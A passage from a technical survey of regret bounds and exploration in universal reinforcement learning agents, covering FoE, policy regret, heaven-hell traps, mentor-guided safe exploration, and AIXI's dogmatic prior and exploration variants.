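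Without this cost, a different exploration rate is best. For one-step blocks, the remaining exponents are b, 1 + a − b and 1 − a, and they are all equal to 2/3 when a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. With suitable constants in the rates, Poland proves that the expected regret with respect to each expert is at most

$$4\bigl(Tn\sqrt{\ln n}\bigr)^{2/3}.$$

Exploration and the lack of lookahead each contribute 3/2 to the factor of 4, and the bonuses contribute the remaining 1. For two experts, the bound is about 2,600 after 10,000 blocks and 1.2 million (0.012 per block) after 100 million blocks.

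Poland and Hutter state that a high-probability version also follows. Azuma's inequality would be too weak for this because it uses the largest possible record, which is n/γ for one-step blocks and has a square of $n^2/\gamma^2$. Freedman's inequality refines it by taking into account the variance of a record, which is only about n/γ. This reduces the regret from estimation errors from $T^{1/2+a}$ to $T^{(1+a)/2}$. At a = 1/3, this is $T^{2/3}$, the same as the other regret terms. With the older rates and two experts, the term after 100 million blocks falls from 14.3 million to about 1.1 million. For one-step blocks, the misprinted theorem happens to give the same figure.

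For unequal weights, the exponent stays slightly above 2/3 and gets closer to it the later experts enter. If blocks last one step and experts enter at block $w^{-s}$, the constant is on the order of $(1/w)^{(4s+1)/3}$. Raising $s$ from 8 to 32 lowers the exponent from 0.75 to 0.69 but, for an expert with weight 1/4, raises the constant from 4.2 million to about $8\times10^{25}$. The average rate can therefore improve to $\tilde T^{-1/3+\varepsilon}$, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger constant.

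The July paper's example with growing blocks can't be right. It combines blocks of length $t^{1/8}$ and an exploration rate of $t^{-1/4}$ with a time-dependent regret of $T^{3/4}$, but in the proof, exploration alone contributes $T^{7/8}$. The claim about $\tilde T^{-1/3+\varepsilon}$ is unaffected, because it allows blocks to grow arbitrarily slowly.

### What no analysis can improve

*Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) studies learners that see the losses only in the rounds they select for a query. FoE is such a learner because it uses only the feedback from exploratory blocks. Its proof already assumes the maximal loss in each of these blocks, so Poland and Hutter conclude that the bound would hold unchanged if every query incurred the maximal loss. They cite a proof that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable in that problem.

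A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. With $m$ queries, a learner can't reliably detect a difference between two experts smaller than about $1/\sqrt m$. Following the wrong one over $T$ rounds then adds about $T/\sqrt m$ to the regret, which is the standard rate for label-efficient prediction that *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) reports. If each query also adds 1, the total is about $m+T/\sqrt m$, which is smallest when $m$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. In a million rounds, 10,000 queries add 10,000 to the regret, and the remaining uncertainty adds about the same amount.

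Exploration can add less regret than this, and adds almost none when there are only two experts and they are almost equally good. But adding a third expert that always loses 1 makes the regret from exploration substantial, because FoE draws that expert in a third of the exploratory blocks. So $T^{2/3}$ is a limit on the regret that FoE itself can guarantee, and Poland's bound reaches it.

The same exponents appear in partial monitoring, a broader family of games with limited feedback. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) recounts how the general regret bound for these games fell from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$. This rate is the best possible in general, although many games allow $\sqrt T$.

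Ordinary bandit problems are among those that allow it, since the learner gets feedback in every round. For them, Auer and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, any number n of options and any number of steps T, some assignment of rewards causes an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\bigl\{\sqrt{nT},\,T\bigr\}.$$

Heuristically, the argument again rests on differences that are too small to detect. Each of the n options gets about T/n trials, so an advantage of about $\sqrt{n/T}$ can go unnoticed, and missing it at every step adds up to a regret of about $\sqrt{nT}$. For two options and 100 million steps, the lower bound is about 700. Poland's improved analysis gives FoE an upper bound of 1.2 million, which is still far above the lower bound for bandit feedback.

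The random bonuses do not cause this gap, since Poland's variant that uses every observation has regret of order $\sqrt{Tn\ln n}$ with the same kind of bonus. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits* (2025) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{nT}$ for a perturbed leader that can observe one option while following another. Poland left open whether a perturbed leader could also reach $\sqrt T$ when the experts are, for example, routes through a network and each route's loss is the sum of the losses of its parts. *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (2026) reports $\sqrt T$ regret for linear problems of this type with general sets of actions.

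These limits apply to regret on the history that occurred. Policy regret is harder to keep low. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, shows that an adversary with limited memory can force policy regret of $T^{2/3}$ even under full feedback.

The bandit lower bound also limits what a universal agent can achieve. With $n=2^{500}$ equally weighted options, the worst-case regret is at least T/20 until T reaches $2^{500}$, which is an average of at least 0.05 per round. Auer and colleagues note that no bound of the form $T^\alpha(\ln n)^\beta$ with α below 1 is possible. The 1/w in FoE's guarantee therefore cannot be replaced by the complexity k unless the experts share a small number of actions or have some other structure that lets the master learn about several of them at once.

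The constant may not have to be as large as $(1/w)^{22}$. Existing lower bounds cover either the growth with T or the dependence on the number of experts. Poland and Hutter left open the problem of finding a lower bound that is tight in both T and 1/w.

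## Environments where a mistake cannot be undone

FoE's regret bounds compare it with the experts only on the history that occurred. If a single wrong action ruins every later step, the experts do badly on those steps too, so FoE can meet its bounds while losing as much as possible. Poland and Hutter illustrate this with an example they call "heaven-hell".

### No regret in hell

The example has two experts, one that always plays 0 ("praying") and one that always plays 1 ("cursing"). An agent that has never cursed is in heaven and loses nothing. Once it has cursed, it is in hell and loses 1 at every later step, whatever it does.

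FoE reaches hell almost immediately. Both experts have a perfect record in heaven, so with equal weights FoE follows the cursing expert with probability 1/2 in every block, exploratory or not. The first curse comes at step 2 on average, and the probability that FoE is still in heaven after ten steps is 1 in 1,024.

Suppose FoE first curses at step 2 of a game with 1,000 steps:

| | Loss in steps 1–2 | Loss in steps 3–1,000 | FoE's total loss minus this total |
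|---|---|---|---|
| FoE | 0 | 998 | |
| Praying expert on FoE's history | 0 | 998 | 0 (regret) |
| Praying expert in control from the start | 0 | 0 | 998 (policy regret) |

As the game goes on, policy regret per step approaches 1, the worst possible value, and ordinary regret stays at 0.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave the general definition of policy regret. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss at step t after the actions $x_1,\dots,x_t$. For an expert that always plays y, the two measures are

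$$\text{regret}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\bigr],$$

$$\text{policy regret}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-f_t(y,\dots,y)\bigr].$$

The second term of ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the agent's actual actions while the agent secretly plays y. Arora and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can keep its regret low by repeating an action that leads to a high loss for every option in the next round, as constant defection does against tit-for-tat.

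A better algorithm would not solve the problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) pairs a similar environment with its mirror image, in which the two actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first leads to hell in one of the two environments. Its expected policy regrets in the two therefore add up to at least T − 1, so at least one of them must be (T − 1)/2 or more. Poland and Hutter likewise conclude that every algorithm without prior knowledge must fail here, which is one reason they measure regret on the actual history.

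### An exit that takes too long

Poland and Hutter also describe a version in which the agent can leave hell. If it is in hell at step t and prays for t steps in a row, it returns to heaven. An agent that starts praying and never stops does well here, because it loses nothing more once it has escaped. Poland and Hutter state without proof that FoE will almost surely end up in hell for good.

A short calculation confirms this. Suppose that blocks last one step and, in FoE's favour, that the perturbed leader always prays. FoE then curses only when it explores, and half of its exploratory draws pick the cursing expert. The probability that it prays without interruption from step t to step 2t − 1 is

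$$\prod_{s=t}^{2t-1}\Bigl(1-\tfrac12 s^{-1/4}\Bigr)\;\le\;\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\int_t^{2t}s^{-1/4}\,ds\Bigr)\;\approx\;e^{-0.45\,t^{3/4}}.$$

This probability is at most 2.6% for a run that starts at step 16, about 6 in 10 million at step 100 and about $10^{-35}$ at step 1,000. Exploration becomes rarer over time, but the required run lengthens so quickly that it contains more and more exploratory steps.

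These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, FoE escapes only finitely many times. It also falls back into hell after every escape, because it never stops exploring. With probability 1, it therefore eventually falls into hell and never escapes again. The probability that a successful run begins at step 100 or later is below one in 100,000.

The actual algorithm does even worse. Both experts lose 1 at every step in hell, so their past losses don't favor praying, and the perturbed leader often curses too. Longer blocks don't help. If block length grows as $t^{1/8}$, the expected number of cursing blocks in a run of the required length still grows as the 2/3 power of the number of steps.

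With an exploration rate of 1/t, the expected number of curses between steps t and 2t would stay at about 0.35, and each run would succeed about 71% of the time if the leader always prayed. But at that rate FoE's loss estimates are too noisy to identify a good leader. Each further curse would also set the agent back by at least as many steps as had passed before it, so the average loss would not go to zero.

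### What the adversary remembers

Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret (growing more slowly than T) against an adversary with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an adversary that reacts only to the agent's first action. Let y be the action the agent is most likely to take first, with probability p. The agent loses nothing in the first round. After that, it loses 1 in every round if its first action was y, and nothing otherwise.

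The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), and an agent that always played some other action would lose nothing. With two actions, p is at least 1/2, so policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Ordinary regret is zero, because the current action never affects the current loss.

Exp3 also fails against an adversary that tracks its calculations. If the adversary sets each option's loss to the probability that Exp3 will choose it next, Exp3's choices become uniformly random in the long run, and its loss grows in proportion to T. An agent that always played the same option would have a loss that grows more slowly than T, because Exp3's calculations would soon give that option a low probability.

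The situation is much better if the adversary's memory is limited. An adversary has memory m if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, while heaven-hell requires unlimited memory because a mistake affects the loss no matter how long ago it happened.

For limited memory, Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret by running it in batches of fixed length τ. The algorithm chooses an action, plays it for τ rounds and then receives the average loss of the batch as if it were the loss of a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the loss is the same as if the agent had played that action from the start. If the original algorithm's regret after J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the version with batches is at most

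$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau,$$

as long as τ is greater than m. Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second, which covers the unrepresentative rounds at the beginning of each batch. For Exp3, the best batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a million rounds and m = 1, each batch lasts 47 rounds and the bound is 0.043 per round. With m = 10, it is 0.23.

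The algorithm doesn't need to know m, but the bound applies only when batches are longer than m. FoE's growing blocks eventually exceed any fixed m, so Poland and Hutter could prove optimality for environments where a strategy can recover in a fixed number of steps. Neither method can handle heaven-hell or an exit that takes longer the later the agent looks for it.

### Policy regret in Markov games

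Since 2024, researchers have extended policy regret to Markov games, which are Markov decision processes with an opponent whose actions also influence what happens next. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, divide play into T episodes of H steps, and every episode starts from the same state. The opponent sees the learner's policy for the current episode and responds with its own, which may also depend on the learner's earlier policies.

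The impossibility result for unlimited memory holds here too, and limited memory is no longer enough. If the opponent can change how it responds from one episode to the next, the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, even if the opponent ignores the learner's policies.

An opponent whose way of responding stays fixed can still respond differently to each policy, so experience with one policy may provide no evidence about the next. Policy regret can then grow in proportion to the number of episodes, $T$, until $T$ is comparable to the number of policies. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{15}$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and give algorithms whose policy regret grows as $\sqrt T$ against such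 opponents.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to games in which the learner can't see the full state. Policy regret again grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game, and a lower bound shows that this growth rate is the best possible.

The algorithm rarely changes its policy. It keeps a set of models consistent with the data and follows the best policy for the most optimistic one. It looks for a new policy when the data rule out that model or the current stretch of episodes reaches its maximum length. This maximum doubles each time, so 20 stretches are enough for a million episodes if none ends early. The opponent's memory matters only at the beginning of each stretch and adds about $mH\ln T$ to the regret. By comparison, Exp3 in batches of 47 rounds can change its action about 21,000 times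 in a million rounds.

This result requires more assumptions than the one for bandits. The opponent's response must be a fixed function of the learner's recent policies and change smoothly with them, and a few consecutive observations must reveal enough about the hidden state. Arora also allows an opponent whose memory never ends completely, provided it fades geometrically. In both papers every episode starts afresh, so a mistake can affect later episodes only through the opponent's memory, and the algorithms work only if that memory is short or fades quickly.

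### Agents that try everything

An agent might still aim for a weaker goal than low policy regret, such as asymptotic optimality. For universal agents, this means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it can still achieve from its current situation. An agent in hell meets this standard because its actions there cannot change its reward.

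*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even asymptotic optimality is dangerous. For any event, including the agent's own destruction, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event at some point or lose the ability to cause it.

An event stays accessible if some computable strategy, followed for k steps from a recognisable type of situation that keeps recurring, causes the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed k and ε > 0. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, because an agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself has presumably lost most of its abilities. They acknowledge that this would be the wrong word for an agent that only plays chess.

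The theorem makes one assumption about the actual environment, called the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's discounted future reward must never get arbitrarily close to 1. The environment can still give a reward of 1 infinitely often, but it cannot do so nearly all the time.

The proof uses a second, imaginary environment. Suppose the agent tries a strategy from a recurring situation nine times and never again. The imaginary environment behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is computable relative to the real one and is consistent with the agent's history. In it, the best possible value is 1 whenever the situation recurs, but the agent's value stays below 1 because it doesn't make the tenth attempt. The agent is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that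 it is optimal in every computable environment.

The same argument applies to any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable strategy infinitely often from every recurring situation. If each attempt at a dangerous strategy destroys the agent with probability ε, the agent survives N attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For ε = 1% and 1,000 attempts, this bound is about 1 in 23,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time, which covers dangers that remain accessible in a fixed share of all steps.

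One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing the possibility by jumping.

The theorem doesn't apply to FoE directly, because FoE's guarantee is relative to its experts. But FoE also keeps trying every active expert, giving each one control infinitely often and for ever longer blocks. If some program in its class has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent whenever it has control for long enough, FoE will eventually destroy itself. With two equally weighted experts, each gets about 667 exploratory blocks in the first 10,000. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent in each block, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of surviving all 667.

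The theorem gives no time by which destruction must happen, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time first. It also doesn't apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal, such as AIXI. Cohen and colleagues conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different goal, and suggest matching the performance of a trusted mentor.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The agent Mentee never explores by itself. It either takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but must be trusted not to explore recklessly.

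Mentee has prior beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor over the next few steps, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run, its expected future reward is at least as high as if the mentor were in control from the same point on. These guarantees assume that Mentee's model classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its planning horizon stays bounded.

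Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. These results are encouraging, but the mentor already knew where the traps were, which was the knowledge that mattered most.

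Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring, if it wrongly believes an untested action is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. The agent ranks its models of the environment by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best.

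For example, suppose the agent gives 90% probability to a model in which a new action earns 0.9 per step and 10% to a model in which it causes a disaster and earns nothing. A familiar action earns 0.5 in both. The new action averages 0.81, so an ordinary Bayesian agent would take it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 would do the same, because the first model alone exceeds the threshold. With β = 0.95, it must consider both models, so it chooses the familiar action.

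Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers.

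Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, the designers can set the model class and β so that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent is never the first to cause the event. The designers don't have to specify the event. If the mentor causes it first, this protection ends. The guarantee also assumes that the model class contains the true environment and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter name intractability as the drawback, since no computer could carry out the required calculations in general.

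### Delegation with a regret bound

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning still compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning of the game. No algorithm can meet this standard in heaven-hell without help. The agent knows a finite list of N hypotheses, and each hypothesis combines a Markov decision process, with finitely many states and actions, with a policy for the advisor. In every hypothesis, the advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability.

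The agent samples a hypothesis according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, the action could lead into a trap, so the agent lets the advisor choose. It learns from the advisor's choice and the result, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

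The agent needs to delegate only once to solve heaven-hell and its mirror image. It doesn't know which action is the curse, so neither action counts as safe, and it delegates. A sane advisor prays, which rules out the hypothesis that praying is the curse. From then on, the agent can pray on its own without any loss.

Let γ be the discount factor, so the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Regret per step is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a horizon of 100 million steps, these are 0.01 and 100, ignoring constants. The constants include a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where N is the number of hypotheses. This factor is about 32 for ten hypotheses, and it makes the bound useless for a class as large as all programs. The designer must also fix the discount factor in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

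The advisor doesn't have to perform well. If every action is safe, an advisor that chooses at random is sane, but an agent that always delegates to it does no better than random.

### The price of avoiding catastrophe

Sums and averages are poor measures of success when an agent cannot recover from a single failure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore treats the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a high average but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

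The agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero as the number of rounds grows, but it requires the mentor's behaviour to be regular enough to learn from limited help. Specifically, the mentor's policy must come from a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard online setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic.

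Mentee's guarantee is consistent with the general result, even though Mentee also stops asking and its class includes all computable environments. The guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. If Mentee falls into a trap, a mentor who takes over there can't get out either, so Mentee still matches the mentor's performance, just as FoE has no regret in hell.

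## How Bayesian universal agents commit and explore

FoE explores on a fixed schedule. AIXI and AIξ have no separate rule for exploration and try an unfamiliar action only if the weighted average over their models gives it the highest expected reward. This is enough for them to learn everything they need in some classes of environments, but in others they settle on a mediocre policy and never discover a better one. Theorists have since designed several agents that explore more.

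### The self-optimising theorem

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, AIξ is too.

The proof is short. Suppose some policy falls short of the optimum by at most Δ in every environment of the class. Its weighted average shortfall is then also at most Δ. AIξ maximises the weighted average reward, so its own weighted average shortfall can't be larger. No policy can beat the optimum in any environment, which means that a shortfall in one environment can't cancel out against a surplus in another. In the true environment μ, with weight $w_\mu$, AIξ therefore satisfies

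$$V^*_\mu-V^{\text{AI}\xi}_\mu\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{w_\mu},$$

where $V_\mu$ is the expected total reward in μ and $V^*_\mu$ is its highest possible value. If the competing policy falls short by 0.01 per step and the true environment has a weight of 1/8, AIξ falls short by at most 0.08 per step. The Bayesian guarantee for reactive problems thus contains a factor of 1/w, whereas the one for passive problems contains only the complexity k. FoE's bound contains 1/w to the power of 22.

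Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, those in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. He constructed a crude competitor that acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps of an $m$-step game, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and then follows the best policy for these estimates. In a million-step game, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1% of the game, and leaves errors of about 1% in the estimates. The competitor's shortfall per step shrinks as $m^{-1/3}$. AIξ has no random phase, but for a finite class the theorem guarantees it the same rate, up to the factor $1/w$. Ignoring other constants, the bound on AIξ's shortfall per step drops to 0.1 after 512,000 steps for an environment with weight 1/8, and after about a trillion steps for weight $2^{-10}$.

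This version of AIξ has to know the length of the game. For endless games, Hutter discounts future rewards, and the result for ergodic processes then requires the agent to look further and further ahead over time. Weighting the reward at step k by $1/k^2$ makes it do so. Under geometric discounting, each step counts less than the one before by a constant factor, so the agent always looks equally far ahead, which may never be far enough to make up for the reward it loses while learning.

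No policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, because none can do well in both heaven-hell and its mirror image. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for AIXI.

Hutter's paper also proves, without any condition on the class, that AIξ is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so in that class the property does not distinguish AIξ from any other policy. If two policies choose different actions after some history, there is a computable environment that produces exactly this history and afterwards rewards only the first policy's choice.

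### Why AIXI can stop exploring

Suppose AIξ considers just two environments. In both, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. In the first, which has a weight of 99%, the only other action always gives 0. In the second, the other action gives 0 the first time, but it unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The discount factor is 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before.

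Sticking to the familiar action is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the other action once, and going back if it fails, is worth

$$0.99\times(0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.5)=0.49995.$$

AIξ sticks to the familiar action. The margin is tiny, but it stays the same at every later step, because both environments give the same rewards as long as the agent doesn't try the other action. AIξ will therefore keep assigning a 1% chance to a reward of 1 and never test it. If the second environment is the true one, AIξ forgoes half of the achievable reward forever. With a discount factor of γ, the test is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds (1 − γ)/γ. This threshold is 1.01% for γ = 0.99 and 0.1% for γ = 0.999, so a more farsighted agent would have tried the other action.

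AIXI can get stuck in the same way. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. He showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can achieve this kind of optimality in the class of all computable stochastic environments, and his proof relies on AIXI eventually ceasing to explore. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but as Leike and Hutter point out, it generally does not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

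### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy π, however poor, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which AIXI follows π as long as π yields a little reward. Under this prior, AIXI expects that deviating from π would lead to hell, where it would never receive reward again.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ of all computable environments. The next ingredient is an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

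$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture. (The weights need only add up to at most 1.)

ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so its belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) whatever it observes. If it deviates, it expects a reward of 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, and it will keep following a policy worth 0.02 per step even if some other action would give a reward of 1 forever.

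The change to the prior is small. With ε = 0.01, it divides the weight of every environment in ξ by 200, which is like making every program about eight bits longer. This would hardly matter in a passive prediction problem, where the bound on the excess loss after 10,000 steps would rise from 0.167 to 0.173 for an environment with weight $2^{-100}$. But it can change AIXI's policy from the best to almost the worst. A theorem limits the effect of switching programming languages on prediction to a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

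A more extreme construction works if the agent cares only about the first m steps. Leike and Hutter describe a programming language in which every program begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the simulated environment. Since all combinations of the extra bits are equally likely under the prior, the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does, and AIXI is indifferent between all policies. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural because its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

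The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, but Leike and Hutter designed it to have this effect, and their theorem doesn't show that a language chosen in good faith would do the same. The prior also isn't always harmful. If π is the policy of always praying, the prior makes AIXI behave perfectly in heaven-hell. FoE's prior weights don't have comparable power, because a low weight delays an expert's entry but can't prevent the master from testing it later.

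*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, extends the result to classes that don't contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with a twin that behaves the same way while the agent follows π but punishes every deviation, and it gives the twin much more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for several agents that learn together, still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of AIXI's failure to become optimal. It suggests alleviating the problem with added exploration, such as Thompson sampling.

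### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward that a policy π can expect in environment μ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best possible value from the same situation is $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two disappears in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap does:

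$$\text{strong: }\;V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0,\qquad \text{weak: }\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]\to 0.$$

Both definitions refer to the histories that the policy itself produces. For random policies or environments, the convergence must occur with probability 1.

For example, suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent takes the bad action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so the average gap between its value and the optimum tends to zero, and the agent is weakly optimal. But its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum at each mistake, so the gap itself does not tend to zero, and the agent is not strongly optimal.

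Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. In one environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 29 "down" moves lowers the agent's value by about a quarter, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making such runs after some step T. A second environment is identical except that 29 "down" moves in a row after step T unlock a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this reward and continues to receive 0.5, although it could have a value of about 0.75.

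A random policy can escape the argument, since its probability of exploring can go to zero without the agent ever stopping for good.

No computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal, for the same reason that no computable master can compete with every computable strategy. If the agent weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy at all can be weakly optimal. With these weights, half of the total weight remaining at step t falls on rewards from step 2t onward. An environment can then require a test that lasts from step t to step 2t, as the exit from hell does, and such tests take up too large a share of the agent's time for it to be weakly optimal.

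### Four ways to add exploration

The agents below use an effective horizon, the number of steps that contains all but a small share of the total discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps contain 99% of that weight.

| Agent | What it follows when not exploring | What triggers exploration | What it does then, and for how long | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst agent | The best policy for the first environment on its list that fits the history | Chance, with probability 1/t at step t | Tosses a coin for each action, for log t steps | Weak optimality in deterministic environments |
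| BayesExp | The Bayes-optimal policy | Expected information gain above a threshold | Follows the most informative policy for an effective horizon | Weak optimality |
| Thompson sampling | The best policy for an environment drawn from its beliefs, for an effective horizon | The draw itself | No separate exploration | Optimality in mean |
| Inq | The Bayes-optimal action | Chance, with a probability that depends on expected information gain | Takes one step of an informative plan, then decides again | Strong optimality if the horizon is bounded |

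None of these agents is computable when the class contains all computable environments.

Long tests are necessary because in some environments an agent can find a better reward only after a particular sequence of actions. Cohen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as taking a random action with a small probability at each step, are asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments. An agent that picks randomly between two actions in 10% of steps, and otherwise plays "up", would play "down" 29 times in a row with probability $0.05^{29}$, or even less if it explores less over time. FoE's growing blocks address the same problem.

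### Random bursts and information gain

Lattimore and Hutter's burst agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were real. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent switches to the next one that fits. The true environment is on the list and no observation contradicts it, so the agent switches only finitely many times.

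The agent might still settle on a wrong model that agrees with everything it has seen. The bursts prevent this if the best policy for the true environment would expose the error within $h$ steps. A burst that lasts long enough has a fixed chance of about $2^{-h}$ of producing the required actions. There are infinitely many bursts, so with probability 1 one of them eventually produces those actions.

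The burst agent explores very little. In its first million steps, it makes about 14 bursts on average, totaling roughly 100 steps, if the logarithm is natural. FoE explores in about 42,000 of its first million blocks. But the burst agent's guarantee doesn't bound how long learning takes. With a discount factor of 0.5, detecting an average gap of 0.1 requires bursts of about seven steps, which start to occur around step 400 and succeed with probability 1/128. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bursts must last about 370 steps. They reach this length around step $10^{160}$, and each then succeeds with probability of about $2^{-369}$.

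BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in later work, replaces the coin tosses with a plan. It measures how much an observation changes its beliefs by the information gain

$$\mathrm{IG}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid\text{after})\,\ln\frac{w(\nu\mid\text{after})}{w(\nu\mid\text{before})},$$

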